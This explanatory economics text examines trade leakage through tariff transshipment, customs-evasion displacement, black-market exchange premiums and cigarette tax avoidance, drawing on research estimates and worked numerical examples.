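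In a later version of the paper, Iyoha and colleagues attributed 8.8 per cent of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021 to rerouting, and 39.8 per cent to value that firms added in Vietnam. The rest came from imported parts and materials, including some from China. New firms accounted for nearly all of the increase in rerouting that the tariffs caused, and firms with Chinese or Hong Kong owners accounted for more than half.

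### Five estimates for the United States

The White House report collects five estimates of yearly transshipment to the United States, from Goldman Sachs, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the Commerce Department, and the supply-chain analysis firms Exiger and Altana.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouted trade, from a statistical model of product flows in 2023 |
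| Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Rounded midpoint of a range from $34.2 to $89.6 billion for 2025, based on Freund's method |
| Exiger | $75 billion | Midpoint between $51.1 billion of suspect shipments and a possible $100 billion |
| Commerce Department | $109 billion | Fall in imports from China of products that Americans bought more of elsewhere in 2025 |
| Altana | $303 billion | Goods that passed through an intermediary site without evidence of substantial transformation |

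The largest figure is more than seven times the smallest, mainly because they measure different things. A company that closed a factory in China and opened a real one in Vietnam would add to the Commerce Department's total. Transport Topics' *Rerouted US Imports Avoiding Trump's Tariffs Top $300B* reports that Altana said only that some of the activity it traced was likely illegal. The upper end of the council's range counts all trade in a suspect product, including trade that existed before the tariffs, while the lower end counts only the increase since then.

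The White House acknowledges that the estimates are not comparable but says they all indicate a large problem. It points out that other countries' share of American imports rose as China's fell, and considers the match too close to be chance. The main alternative explanation, that factories moved, would produce the same match. The White House also imposed the tariffs and defends them, so it has an interest in blaming fraud when Chinese goods keep arriving. It concedes in its report that charging countries different tariff rates creates the incentive to cheat.

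The Commerce Department also made a narrower estimate, adapting the method of Iyoha and colleagues, and found 67 billion dollars of transshipment through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. This is the most informative number in the report, though it probably overstates what the tariffs caused. In Vietnam, the average tariff increase of 2018 and 2019 raised province-level rerouting by only about 14 per cent above its 2018 level, so most of the trade counted as rerouting already existed when the tariffs were just beginning. The effect may have been larger in 2025, when the gap between tariff rates was much wider.

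To estimate lost revenue, the White House multiplies each total by an assumed tariff difference of 25, 35 or 45 per cent, which gives 10 to 136 billion dollars a year. This assumes that the same goods would have come directly from China at the full tariff, but some buyers would have bought less or found another supplier.

Broader trade figures are weaker evidence still. Brookings' *China's transshipment of goods to the US* (2025) noted that China's trade surplus with 14 other economies had risen by more than its surplus with the United States had fallen. Brookings called this circumstantial evidence, and some of the goods sent to those economies may have gone to local buyers. According to The Maritime Executive's *Vietnam is winning the trade wars*, Vietnam's exports to the United States and to the rest of the world each grew by roughly 34 billion dollars in a year. Evasion of American tariffs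 cannot explain the growth in sales to other countries.

### When officials close one route

Freund compares policing transshipment to whack-a-mole, because exporters can move to another country when officials watch Vietnam and Mexico more closely. Such displacement is hard to measure because evaders do not disclose when they change methods, but *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) found a case of it in Philippine customs records.

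The Philippine government had hired private inspectors to check the value and classification of goods before they left certain countries. Shipments worth less than 5,000 dollars were exempt, so importers split their cargoes or understated values to stay below the limit. In May 1990 the government lowered the limit to 2,500 dollars without warning, and shipments declared just under the new limit multiplied. In November it lowered the limit to 500 dollars, and shipments declared just under 2,500 dollars declined.

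The inspections applied to imports from nine Asian origins, including Japan and Hong Kong, so Yang compared these with imports from everywhere else. Relative to the comparison group, the share of imports in shipments worth 500 to 5,000 dollars fell by 1.7 percentage points, but the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Licensed manufacturers in these zones could import materials free of duty and inspection, and local informants told Yang that some goods leaked into the domestic market. Across all the methods he could observe, Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

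Yang attributes the switch to the costs of each method. Splitting cargoes takes little preparation but gets expensive as a trader hides more. Using a zone requires a licence or a partner inside it, but after that each shipment is easy. Suppose an importer owes 100,000 pesos in duty, and the cost of hiding goods rises with the square of the share hidden.

| Method | Share of duty evaded | Duty saved | Cost | Net gain |
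|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting cargoes, before the reform | 50% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Splitting cargoes, after the reform | 25% | 25,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Using a zone | 80% | 80,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |

Each row shows the share that earns the importer most under that method. Before the reform, splitting cargoes was the better choice. The reform doubles the cost of splitting, so the importer moves to the zone and evades 80 per cent of the duty instead of 50. An importer who owes only 60,000 pesos would lose money in the zone, because the duty saved would not cover the fixed cost. That importer keeps splitting cargoes and evades 15 per cent instead of 30. The reform can therefore reduce evasion among small importers and increase it among larger ones.

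In the records, displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, which fits this account and suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty and not just the delay of an inspection. Some of the shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could become entitled to the exemption by moving into a zone.

A change in the rules for valuing goods had a similar effect. Before a country joins the World Trade Organization, its customs officers may use their own judgement or a reference price to value imports, and a corrupt officer can accept a low value in return for a bribe. Members must follow the organization's Customs Valuation Agreement, which generally obliges officers to accept the exporter's invoice price. *WTO accession and tariff evasion* (Javorcik and Narciso, 2017) examines 15 countries that joined between 1996 and 2008. Before the rules applied,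 importers understated prices more on goods with higher tariffs. Afterwards that link disappeared, but importers began to understate quantities more on higher-tariff goods.

Ecuador is a useful check because it joined the WTO five years before it had to apply the valuation agreement. In a column for VoxEU, Javorcik and Narciso report that the link between tariffs and understated prices lasted through the delay and ended with it. This suggests that the valuation rules, rather than membership in general, broke the link, although the evidence comes from only one country. Javorcik and Narciso describe the later effect on quantities as quite large, so the rules changed how importers cheated without ending the evasion.

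Displacement does not always cancel out enforcement. *Integrity for Hire*, a companion paper by Yang (2008), found that countries which hired private inspectors later collected much more in import duties, while the growth of their other tax revenue hardly changed. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, by Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, showed that such inspections could in theory increase or reduce fraud, and estimated that they reduced it in the Philippines. These findings are compatible with the results of the 1990 reform. A programme that inspects most imports makes many forms of evasion more expensive at once, whereas the lower limit closed one exemption and left the duty-free zones uninspected.

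## What does a black-market exchange premium measure?

Some false invoices are profitable only because a dollar has two prices, the official one and the black-market one. The percentage difference between them, called the parallel premium, is one of the few numbers about illegal dealing that anyone can look up every day, so economists often use it to judge how much strain a country's currency controls are under. But because the premium is based on prices, it can double in a day without any increase in the number of dollars crossing the border.

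### How rationing creates a second price

Malawi shows how a parallel market starts. In 2025 the official price of a dollar was about 1,750 kwacha, and people wanted far more dollars at that price than the authorities had. According to *Does Malawi's exchange rate regime keep prices low?* (Changaya, Comstock and colleagues, 2026), officials used opaque and discretionary rules to decide who got dollars first, and some buyers never reached the front of the queue. People who could not wait bought dollars informally at a median price of 4,400 kwacha, a premium of about 151 per cent.

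A premium works as a tax on anyone who has to sell dollars at the official price. If that price is 100 pesos and the parallel price is 150, an exporter who surrenders a dollar receives 100 pesos for something worth 150 and loses a third of its market value. This fraction equals the premium divided by one plus the premium. An exporter who has to surrender only half the dollars loses a sixth of their total market value.

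| Parallel price when the official price is 100 | Premium | Share of market value the exporter loses |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 9% |
| 150 | 50% | 33% |
| 251 (Malawi, 2025) | 151% | 60% |
| 4,364 (Ghana's highest year-end figure, 1970–89) | 4,264% | 98% |

The Ghanaian figure comes from Kiguel and O'Connell's *Parallel Exchange Rates in Developing Countries* (1995), which summarises World Bank case studies of eight countries.

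The table overstates the loss if the parallel price is higher than the free-market price would be. Exporters driven out of the official market may come back once the government removes the controls, and the extra dollars would bring the price down. If a dollar would cost 130 pesos in a free market, the exporter in the example loses 23 per cent, not 33.

Whoever buys dollars at the official price collects the tax. In Argentina the central bank bought more dollars from private firms than it sold to them, and Kiguel and O'Connell estimate that it gained about 2.1 per cent of GDP a year from the gap between the official and parallel rates. In Venezuela the state earned the oil dollars and sold them cheaply to the private sector, at an estimated cost of 20.5 per cent of GDP a year. That estimate values every dollar at the parallel rate. If a dollar was worth 60 per cent of that rate, the cost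 was 4.7 per cent.

### A stock of dollars and a flow of dollars

The standard account of how the premium moves is the model of Brazil's market in *The Black Market for Dollars in Brazil* (Dornbusch, Dantas and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1983), which first appeared in Portuguese in 1982 as *O mercado negro de dólares no Brasil*. Holding dollars was illegal in Brazil, but people openly traded about 10 million dollars a day. Between 1974 and early 1981 the premium averaged 15 per cent and swung widely.

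The first part of the model concerns the stock of dollars that people already hold. Let *B* be the number of black-market dollars, *E* the price of one in local money, and *A* the value of people's local assets, such as bank deposits. People want to keep a certain share of their wealth in dollars:

*EB* / (*A* + *EB*) = *h*

The share *h* rises with the relative yield on dollars, which is the interest on dollars plus the rise people expect in their price, minus the interest on local assets. On any given day *B* is fixed, so the price *E* adjusts until people are willing to hold the dollars that exist.

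Suppose people hold 2 million black-market dollars and local assets worth 1,200 million pesos, and want a fifth of their wealth in dollars. The black-market price must be 150 pesos per dollar, because the dollars are then worth 300 million pesos out of 1,500 million. If a political scare makes people want a quarter of their wealth in dollars, the price has to rise to 200. With the official price at 100, the premium rises from 50 to 100 per cent without any smuggling.

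The second part concerns the flow of dollars into and out of the black market. In Brazil, coffee smugglers and Argentine tourists brought dollars in. People who smuggled in manufactured goods took them out, as did Brazilian tourists, who could buy only 1,000 dollars each at the official rate. A higher premium attracts more dollars and discourages people from spending them, so the stock grows. In the example, it grows until people hold about 2.67 million dollars, a quarter of their wealth at the old price of 150. A change in what people want to hold therefore moves the premium at once, and smuggling and tourism gradually bring it back. The first jump would be slightly smaller than in the example, because people who foresee the later fall in price want fewer dollars.

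One weakness is that Dornbusch and colleagues assume the market always takes the one path that leads back to a stable premium, though they admit that nothing in the model forces it to. A premium that rises only because everyone expects it to keep rising would also fit the equations.

Brazilian data support much of the model. The premium was about 11 percentage points higher in November and December, before the tourist season, than in March and April, after it. This pattern was predictable, so in principle speculators could have bought dollars in March and sold them in November until the difference disappeared. Dornbusch and colleagues infer that people did not treat black-market dollars and local assets as close substitutes. The premium also fell when Argentine prices rose relative to Brazilian ones, which made Brazil cheaper for tourists.

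Later tests gave broadly similar results. Shachmurove (1997), in *The Premium in Black Dollar Markets*, used monthly data for developing countries from 1985 to 1989. Malone and ter Horst, in *The Black Market for Dollars in Venezuela*, applied a model of the same kind to the exchange controls Venezuela imposed in 2003. They found that the previous premium, the speed at which the black-market rate was falling and changes in official reserves all helped explain the current premium.

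### When people expect a devaluation

Suppose the official price is 100 pesos, the parallel price is 150, and people learn that in six months the government will raise the official price to 130. If nothing else changes, the premium will eventually return to 50 per cent, which means a parallel price of 195. Anyone who holds dollars until then will make a large profit, so people try to buy at once. The parallel price jumps, say to 170, and keeps rising over the six months, perhaps to 190.

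On the day of the devaluation, the parallel price does not move because everyone expected the change. The premium falls from 90 to 46 per cent because the official price has risen. People then run down the extra dollars that the high premium had drawn into the black market, and the premium creeps back to 50 per cent. In this story, the premium jumps first and causes the leakage.

Brazil went through something like this in 1979, when a new finance minister took office in August and devalued in December. Dornbusch and colleagues estimate that the premium was about 7 percentage points higher than usual in the months between, while the devaluation was 30 per cent. An average over those months would hide any peak near the end, and many people may have doubted the size or date of the devaluation.

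*Special Exchange Rates for Capital Account Transactions* (Dornbusch 1985) describes sharper examples from Argentina. In July 1982 the government froze interest rates below inflation to reduce firms' debts and its own. People moved out of peso assets, and within a day the premium was above 100 per cent. Exporters then began understating their invoices, which cost the government dollars and export tax. The premium passed 100 per cent again before the presidential election of late 1983, and it fell by 40 points the day after the vote.

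In Tanzania the premium reached nearly 800 per cent before the devaluation of April 1986. Kiguel and O'Connell warn that the premium and the devaluation probably affected each other. The high premium drew dollars away from the official market, which may have forced the government into a larger or earlier devaluation. Even after allowing for this, the studies they review agree that an expected devaluation raises the premium.

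### What trade taxes do to the premium

In the long run, smuggling affects the premium because smugglers both supply and use black-market dollars. *Currency Inconvertibility, Trade Taxes and Smuggling* (Braga de Macedo, 1987) starts from a rule that the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria published in 1764. With a 50 per cent tariff, a smuggler who risks only the cargo breaks even when officers seize one load in three. This follows from the break-even formula when there is no fine or crossing cost.

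Braga de Macedo adds that an import smuggler must buy the goods with black-market dollars. The table assumes a tariff of 50 per cent and an export tax of 20 per cent. At that tariff, a premium of 20 per cent raises the cost of the goods by a fifth, so the smuggler breaks even if one load in five is lost. If the premium equals the tariff, smuggling imports makes no profit even when every load gets through. A high premium helps export smugglers, because they sell their dollar earnings on the black market.

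| Premium | Loads an import smuggler can afford to lose | Loads an export smuggler can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 47% | none |
| 0% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | none | 47% |

If nobody sends money abroad to keep it there, the dollars from smuggled exports have to pay for smuggled imports. The premium then settles between minus 20 and plus 50 per cent. In Braga de Macedo's model, changes in the long-run premium are a weighted average of changes in the two trade taxes.

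The premium can fall while smuggling increases. A higher tariff increases import smuggling, so smugglers want more dollars and the premium rises. A higher export tax increases export smuggling, so smugglers bring in more dollars and the premium falls. Capital flight raises the premium and export smuggling but reduces import smuggling.

The tariff is an upper limit on the premium only if legal importers can buy all the dollars they want at the official exchange rate. When the government rations dollars, imported goods become scarce and sell for more than the world price plus tariff. The premium can then rise far above any tariff, as it did in Ghana and Tanzania.

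### What drove premiums in the World Bank cases

The World Bank study covered Argentina, Ghana, Mexico, Sudan, Tanzania, Turkey, Venezuela and Zambia. Premiums lasted longest where governments printed money to cover their deficits while holding the official exchange rate down. The example above shows why. If the government prints money until people's peso assets double to 2,400 million, and they still want a fifth of their wealth in the same 2 million dollars, the parallel price doubles to 300. With the official price still at 100, the premium rises from 50 to 200 per cent.

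A devaluation to 200 would bring the premium back to 50 per cent, but only until the government prints more money. Kiguel and O'Connell found that a devaluation without other reforms often lowered the premium for less than three months. Sudan devalued heavily four times in the 1980s, and each time the premium dropped, then climbed past 100 per cent before the next devaluation. Turkey and Ghana achieved lasting reductions by cutting their deficits and letting the official rate move.

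A high premium can also make the shortage of official dollars worse. Exporters smuggle or understate their invoices, so the central bank receives fewer dollars. The bank then cuts the allocation to legal importers, who turn to the parallel market. In Tanzania, after the coffee boom ended in 1978, the government tightened exchange controls instead of devaluing, and official exports and import allocations fell further. Tanzania's recorded exports fell from 28.4 per cent of GDP in 1970 to 15.6 per cent in 1985. In Ghana they fell from 23.9 to 11.6 per cent.

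This spiral is not automatic. If exporters sell 20 million dollars on the parallel market instead of to the central bank, and the central bank cuts its sales to importers by the same amount, supply and demand on the parallel market both rise by 20 million. The premium rises further only if some of the diverted dollars stay abroad or if total exports shrink. Both are likely, because a large premium encourages people to hold foreign money, and farmers who lose most of the value of a crop grow less of it.

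Much of the fall in official exports, however, is diversion to unofficial channels. Kiguel and O'Connell report a study of forty devaluations by Steven Kamin, which found that official exports fell before a devaluation as the premium rose and recovered surprisingly fast afterwards. Changes in the premium affected official exports more than changes in the official exchange rate did. The fast recovery suggests diversion because exporters can quickly go back to declaring their goods, whereas replanting a crop such as cocoa takes more than a few months.

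Dollars also leak out through legal allowances. In late 1982, when Brazil's premium was close to 100 per cent, anyone, including a child, could still buy 1,000 dollars at the official rate for a trip abroad. Reselling them made a profit of about 500 dollars at the black-market rate. Dornbusch writes of mothers who flew back and forth to Miami with babies, who travelled free, and estimates that the allowance may have cost Brazil's reserves up to 1 billion dollars. The travellers broke no rule when they bought the dollars, so beyond the official price they paid little more than the air fare.

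### Closing the gap

Some governments unified their exchange rates quickly, and others did so in stages. Mexico, Venezuela and Argentina unified quickly during crises between 1987 and 1989. Venezuela's premium was close to 200 per cent when it floated its currency. Ghana, Tanzania and Turkey gradually moved transactions to a more realistic rate. Ghana's premium fell from more than 2,000 per cent at the start of 1983 to 24 per cent in April 1988. The unified rate usually ended up close to the old parallel rate.

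Attempts failed where governments kept financing deficits with new money, as in Sudan and in two earlier Argentine attempts. Zambia's first attempt collapsed after its export prices fell relative to its import prices. Many governments also delayed because people with access to cheap dollars profited from the controls. In Ghana, governments also feared devaluing because a military coup had immediately followed the 1971 devaluation.

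Nigeria unified its exchange rates in June 2023. *Nigeria's Shift to a Floating Regime*, an IMF paper (Melo Fernandes and Stumphius, 2026), puts the earlier black-market premium at about 30 per cent on average and above 70 per cent in the worst periods. After the reform the premium averaged about 9 per cent, but the official rate became more volatile. The standard deviation of its monthly changes rose from about 2.7 per cent to about 11.6 per cent, partly because the market was still adjusting.

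Ethiopia moved to a market-determined exchange rate in July 2024, when the premium was above 100 per cent. The premium was close to zero by early September, rose to about 16 per cent in late October, fell below 10 per cent for the rest of the year, and was back at about 17 per cent in early May 2025. In *Potential Drivers of Post-Reform Parallel Market Premium*, also an IMF paper, Gurhy, Lee and Garimella (2025) name three structural causes. Ethiopia kept some restrictions on payments for trade and travel, including a 2.5 per cent commission on sales of foreign currency. It allowed almost no investment abroad, while savers at home earned less than inflation. Its financial market was also thin, with one state bank holding about half of all bank assets and no way for importers to insure against a fall in the currency.

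Gurhy and colleagues compared Ethiopia with three countries that had made similar reforms.

| Country | Share of cross-border financial transactions under regulation | Premium six months after the main adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | 70–80% | 48% |
| Ethiopia | 70–80% | 12.4% |
| Egypt | 10–20% | 0.2% |
| Nigeria | 10–20% | 0.3% |

The pattern suggests that a premium persists where investment rules are closed, because people there have no legal way to move savings abroad. But the comparison covers only four countries, and Angola had also devalued less at the outset. The Nigerian figure is for a single month, and the premium has averaged 9 per cent since June 2023, so it was often much wider. The commission can account for only a small part of Ethiopia's 17 per cent premium.

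The evidence on savers' returns is weaker than it looks. Gurhy and colleagues use the return on holding dollars to explain the parallel premium, but they estimate that return partly from how much the parallel rate later fell. Their measure of the return therefore already includes part of what it is meant to explain.

Argentina loosened its currency controls in April 2025, letting individuals buy dollars without the old monthly limit and allowing the peso to float within a band. The street price of the dollar had been roughly a quarter above the official price, and the gap shrank to less than 10 percent within days. Companies still faced some limits, such as on sending out profits from earlier years. Kiguel and O'Connell had counted Argentina's unification of 1989 as a lasting success, but the government brought controls back in 2011, lifted them, and brought them back again in 2019.

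Malawi still had its fixed rate in February 2026, when the informal price of a dollar was about 4,050 kwacha. The government defended the rate as protection against inflation. Changaya and colleagues found that food prices followed the informal rate, because most food importers could not get official dollars. They estimated that moving to one rate, together with two fuel price rises that had already happened, would raise consumer prices by 5.3 per cent in the short run. That may be too low, because after the devaluation of November 2023 urban food prices rose by 21 per cent, although the informal price of a dollar rose by only 13 per cent.

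### Reading the number

A premium can reflect rationing, an expected devaluation, a loss of confidence in local assets or a change in trade taxes. It also includes a charge for legal risk, which can make the premium negative. In early 1981, when tight monetary policy had made cruzeiro assets attractive, Brazilians sold black-market dollars for less than the official price. They could not take the dollars to a bank because they had no right to own them. The discount, which Dornbusch and colleagues describe as a laundering fee, disappeared when the government announced that banks could buy dollars from anyone without asking for identification.

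Some economists use the premium as a general sign of bad policy. Kiguel and O'Connell report a study by Barro and Lee that links a 10 per cent premium to annual growth that is nearly half a percentage point lower. This link does not show that the premium itself slows growth, because the money-financed deficits and import controls that produce a premium can slow growth on their own.

The premium is hardest to interpret as a measure of leakage when it is small. Two countries could both ban people from moving savings abroad and both have a premium of 5 per cent. In the first, inflation is low and banks pay good interest, so few people want to move their savings and few would break the law to do it. In the second, almost everyone wants dollars, but a friendly supplier will inflate an invoice for a fee of 4 per cent. The premium there cannot rise much above 5 per cent, because at any higher price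 more people would fake invoices and sell the dollars. The same small premium can therefore occur at a boundary that hardly leaks and at one that leaks a great deal.

A premium near zero may also not indicate how much smuggling occurs. Kiguel and O'Connell note that Indonesia, Uruguay and the African countries that use the CFA franc let people move money abroad freely. Their parallel currency markets stayed thin and their premiums were small or zero, despite substantial tariffs, import quotas and illegal trade. Smugglers there could buy dollars legally, so their demand did not affect the black-market price.

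An economist needs quantities as well as the premium to tell a tight boundary from a leaky one. If the central bank receives far fewer dollars than trading partners' import records imply, exporters are probably diverting dollars, even when the premium is only 5 per cent. This comparison would miss dollars that Brazilian tourists buy legally and resell, because no shipment is involved.

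## What do cigarettes show about open borders with unequal taxes?

For cigarettes, economists can observe the price gap and, at least roughly, the quantity that leaks across state lines. American states publish their tax rates, and most require a stamp on every pack as proof of tax payment. Nobody inspects cars at state lines, so the chance of detection there is close to zero. The break-even formula therefore reduces to little more than a comparison of the tax difference with the cost of the drive.

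### Four sources of cheaper cigarettes

| Source | Who carries the cigarettes | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border shopping | Smokers, for their own use | In the cheaper state |
| Small-scale bootlegging | Drivers who resell a carload | In the cheaper state |
| Organised bootlegging | Firms that supply shops by the vanload | In the cheaper state |
| Untaxed or counterfeit supply | Importers, illegal factories, resellers of tax-free packs | None |

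Many states let residents bring back only a carton or two (a carton is ten packs), so shopping within that limit is legal avoidance, not leakage. The Mackinac Center (2016), a free-market think tank in Michigan, calls small purchases for personal use "casual smuggling" and long hauls by van or lorry "commercial smuggling". Untaxed packs include those that outsiders buy free of state tax on Native American reservations and military bases.

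### The arithmetic of a trip

Suppose the tax is 4 dollars a pack lower across the state line and the round trip costs 60 dollars in fuel and time.

| Packs | Tax saved | Journey cost per pack | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 | $6.00 | −$20 |
| 15 | $60 | $4.00 | $0 |
| 100 | $400 | $0.60 | $340 |
| 3,000 | $12,000 | $0.02 | $11,940 |

The journey costs the same whatever the driver carries, so the cost per pack falls as the load grows. A pack-a-day smoker would need more than three months to use up 100 packs, and few smokers would make the trip to stock up for that long. A bootlegger can sell the whole load in a day and, even after giving customers half the saving, makes 140 dollars on 100 packs. Fixed costs therefore favour large operators, up to the point where a bigger load attracts the police.

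Distance matters most to smokers who buy few packs at a time. If a pack is 4 dollars cheaper across the border and driving costs 60 cents a mile, a smoker buying ten packs saves money only if the border is less than about 33 miles away. For twenty packs, the limit is about 67 miles. A commuter who already crosses the border every day has no extra driving cost and saves the full 4 dollars on a single pack.

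### Evidence from smokers and from litter

Lovenheim's *How Far to the Border?* (2008) estimated that 13 to 25 per cent of American consumers bought cigarettes in border localities. It used four waves of a national survey that asked people about their smoking, and accounted for how far each person lived from a cheaper border. On average, a higher home-state price had no detectable effect on how much people smoked, but the effect varied a great deal with distance. A 2007 version of the paper adds that if nobody could shop elsewhere, smoking would fall when the price rose, though by a smaller percentage than the price increase.

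Litter provides evidence that does not depend on what smokers report. In 2007, state and local taxes on a pack of cigarettes were 4.05 dollars in Chicago and 1.37 dollars outside the surrounding county, according to Newswise's *Litter Study Shows Chicago Misses 75 Percent of Cigarette Taxes*. The economist David Merriman sent teams to collect discarded packs in 100 Chicago neighbourhoods and places nearby, and checked their tax stamps. *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance* (Merriman, 2010) reports that three quarters of the packs found in Chicago had no Chicago stamp. The 2.68-dollar tax difference cut the probability of a local stamp by almost 60 per cent, while each extra mile from the lower-tax state border raised it by about 1 per cent.

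A missing stamp does not prove smuggling, because a visitor may have bought the pack at home and dropped it in Chicago. People who litter may also differ from other smokers, and Chicago is an extreme case. *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Noncompliance* (Wang, Merriman and Chaloupka, 2016) analysed litter from 132 American communities and found that on average 21 per cent of packs lacked the right tax, with the share in each community ranging from none to all. The financial gain from avoiding the tax explained more of this variation than any other factor measured.

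Chernick and Merriman (2013), in *Using Littered Pack Data to Estimate Cigarette Tax Avoidance in NYC*, collected littered packs before and after New York State raised its cigarette tax in June 2008. The share without a tax stamp rose from 15 to 24 per cent. Avoidance was highest in poor neighbourhoods and in those fairly close to a reservation.

Estimates for the same place can still differ widely. For Washington, D.C., the Mackinac Center cites Lovenheim's estimate that 63 per cent of cigarettes consumed were smuggled, and DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu's estimate of 18 per cent. DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu measured consumers' cross-border purchases directly, whereas Lovenheim inferred them from how smoking varied with prices and distance, a method that may also pick up organised smuggling.

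### Organised bootlegging

Littered packs do not show who brought them in. In *Interstate Cigarette Bootlegging*, Thursby and Thursby (1994) tried to isolate the smuggling done by firms. They explain that firms usually bought packs from a wholesaler in a low-tax state such as North Carolina, paid that state's tax, and paid the wholesaler extra to leave off the state's stamp. The firms then added counterfeit stamps of the high-tax state and sold the packs alongside legal ones, much like importers who hide smuggled goods among declared ones.

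Sales in the source states fit this account. In 1965 Kentucky sold 129 packs a person, about the national average. By 1978, after taxes elsewhere had risen, it sold 225 against an average of 134. Some of those packs went to shoppers from neighbouring states. To separate this shopping from commercial smuggling, Thursby and Thursby used annual data for 39 states and the District of Columbia from 1972 to 1990. They estimated demand in each state, allowing for prices in neighbouring states, reservations and military bases. They counted a shortfall in legal sales as commercial smuggling if it grew with the tax difference from North Carolina.

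One version of the model put commercial smuggling at 7.8 per cent of sales in 1976, which cost these states 635 million dollars in revenue at 1990 prices. Another version put it at 3.5 per cent and 278 million dollars. Both imply that firms smuggled less in the early 1980s than in the early 1970s. Thursby and Thursby attribute the decline mainly to inflation, which had reduced the real value of state taxes and therefore the gap between them.

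In 1978 Congress made it a federal crime to ship more than 60,000 untaxed cigarettes, and officials credited the law with the decline. But Thursby and Thursby found that smuggling was one or two packs a person higher in 1979 than it would have been without the law. They suggest that states cut back their own enforcement once the federal government stepped in, although the federal agency had no tax auditors. This is plausible but weakly supported. The estimate would include the effect of anything else that made smuggling easier after 1978. In the model, tougher state penalties also go with more smuggling, perhaps because states with a serious problem adopted them.

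### How leakage distorts sales figures and revenue

Suppose a state raises its tax from $3.00 to $3.80 a pack, which raises the price from $8.00 to $8.80. Smokers cut back by 4 per cent, and the share of packs they buy across the border rises from 10 to 15 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Packs smoked | 100 | 96 |
| Packs bought across the border | 10 | 14.4 |
| Packs taxed at home | 90 | 81.6 |
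| Revenue | $270 | $310 |

Legal sales fall by 9 per cent, so an economist who looks only at sales will conclude that the tax reduced smoking more than twice as much as it did. Surveys of smoking can instead understate the effect, as in Lovenheim's data, because smokers who shop elsewhere do not pay the home price and barely respond to it. Legal sales also depend on neighbours' taxes. According to a literature review in *Tax Induced Cigarette Smuggling in the United States*, Goel and Nelson (2011) found that a 10 per cent rise in the lowest neighbouring tax increases a state's legal sales by about 3 per cent.

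In the example, leakage reduces but does not eliminate the revenue from the tax rise. Without the extra cross-border buying, the state would have collected 328 dollars. The tax rises by 27 per cent, so revenue would drop below the original 270 dollars only if taxed sales fell by more than about 21 per cent, from 90 packs to under 71. In New York the stamped share of packs fell by only about a tenth, from 85 to 76 per cent, though Chernick (2014) reports that smoking also declined. Wang and colleagues' 2014 poster, *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Avoidance*, concludes that avoidance will "rarely if ever" make revenue fall after a tax rise.

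### Australia, where revenue did fall

Australia has no land border and one national tobacco tax, so its smokers cannot drive to a cheaper state. Most of its illegal cigarettes arrive by sea or air with no tax paid. The federal excise reached almost 1.50 Australian dollars a cigarette in September 2025, or about A$30 on a pack of 20. Legal packs cost nearly A$50 and smuggled ones about A$15, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Extent of Australia's Illicit Tobacco Crisis Coming to Light*.

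Australia's tobacco excise receipts fell from A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 to A$12.6 billion in 2022–23 and A$7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*. The federal *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) subtracts legal imports from estimated consumption to estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of tobacco was illicit. It puts the evaded excise at A$7.7 to 11.8 billion, but notes that this assumes smokers would have bought the same amount of legal tobacco. Many would have bought less at three times the price, so the true loss is probably smaller.

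Legal imports more than halved between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Legal prices have risen by an average of 12 per cent a year since 2016. At that rate, they would have risen about 25 per cent over those two years, which would not normally be enough to halve sales. The wide price gap made smuggling profitable, but the speed of the fall in legal imports suggests that illegal cigarettes had also become much easier to buy.

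Australian officers seized a record 2,244 tonnes of illicit tobacco in 2024–25. Australians smoked an estimated 3,900 to 6,000 tonnes that got through, so officers caught roughly 27 to 37 per cent of the supply. If a pack costs A$3 to make, ship and hide, and the importer sells it to a shop for A$8, an importer who loses one pack in three spends A$9 on three packs and sells the other two for A$16. Officers would have to seize more than 62 per cent to make the trade unprofitable. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by opposition politicians in the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, quotes the Australian Border Force as saying that it "can't seize this problem away".

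Penalties added little to what smugglers lost in cargo. Fines for illicit tobacco and vapes came to A$27.6 million in 2024–25, about half a per cent of the A$5.6 billion that the Commissioner estimates criminals made from tobacco alone.

### Disagreement about the size of the market

Tobacco companies want lower taxes, and a large illicit market helps their case. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports a finding by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) that British manufacturers exaggerate the size of the illicit market threefold. ASH campaigns for tighter controls on tobacco, so it has an interest in a low estimate.

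Australia's official estimates of illicit tobacco are high, but they disagree. The tax office put unpaid tobacco duty at 19.6 per cent of the total in 2023–24, but acknowledged in *Latest estimates and findings* that its method probably understates the market. In *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), the Australian Bureau of Statistics used traces of nicotine in sewage, from plants that serve about 60 per cent of the population, to estimate that illicit sources supplied 80 per cent of nicotine in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2017. That figure includes vapes and pouches, and the estimate for tobacco as the Commissioner defines it is 69 per cent. The opposition task force nonetheless said that up to 80 per cent of tobacco was illicit, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australian Party Calls for 80% Tobacco Tax Cut* (2026).

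The ABS also found that nicotine consumption per person rose 22 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Yet SBS reported that the share of people who told a national survey they smoked daily fell from 8.3 per cent in 2022–23 to 5.6 per cent in 2025. Both findings may be right if more people vape and the remaining smokers smoke more because cigarettes are cheap. Some smokers may also deny smoking to hide illegal purchases.

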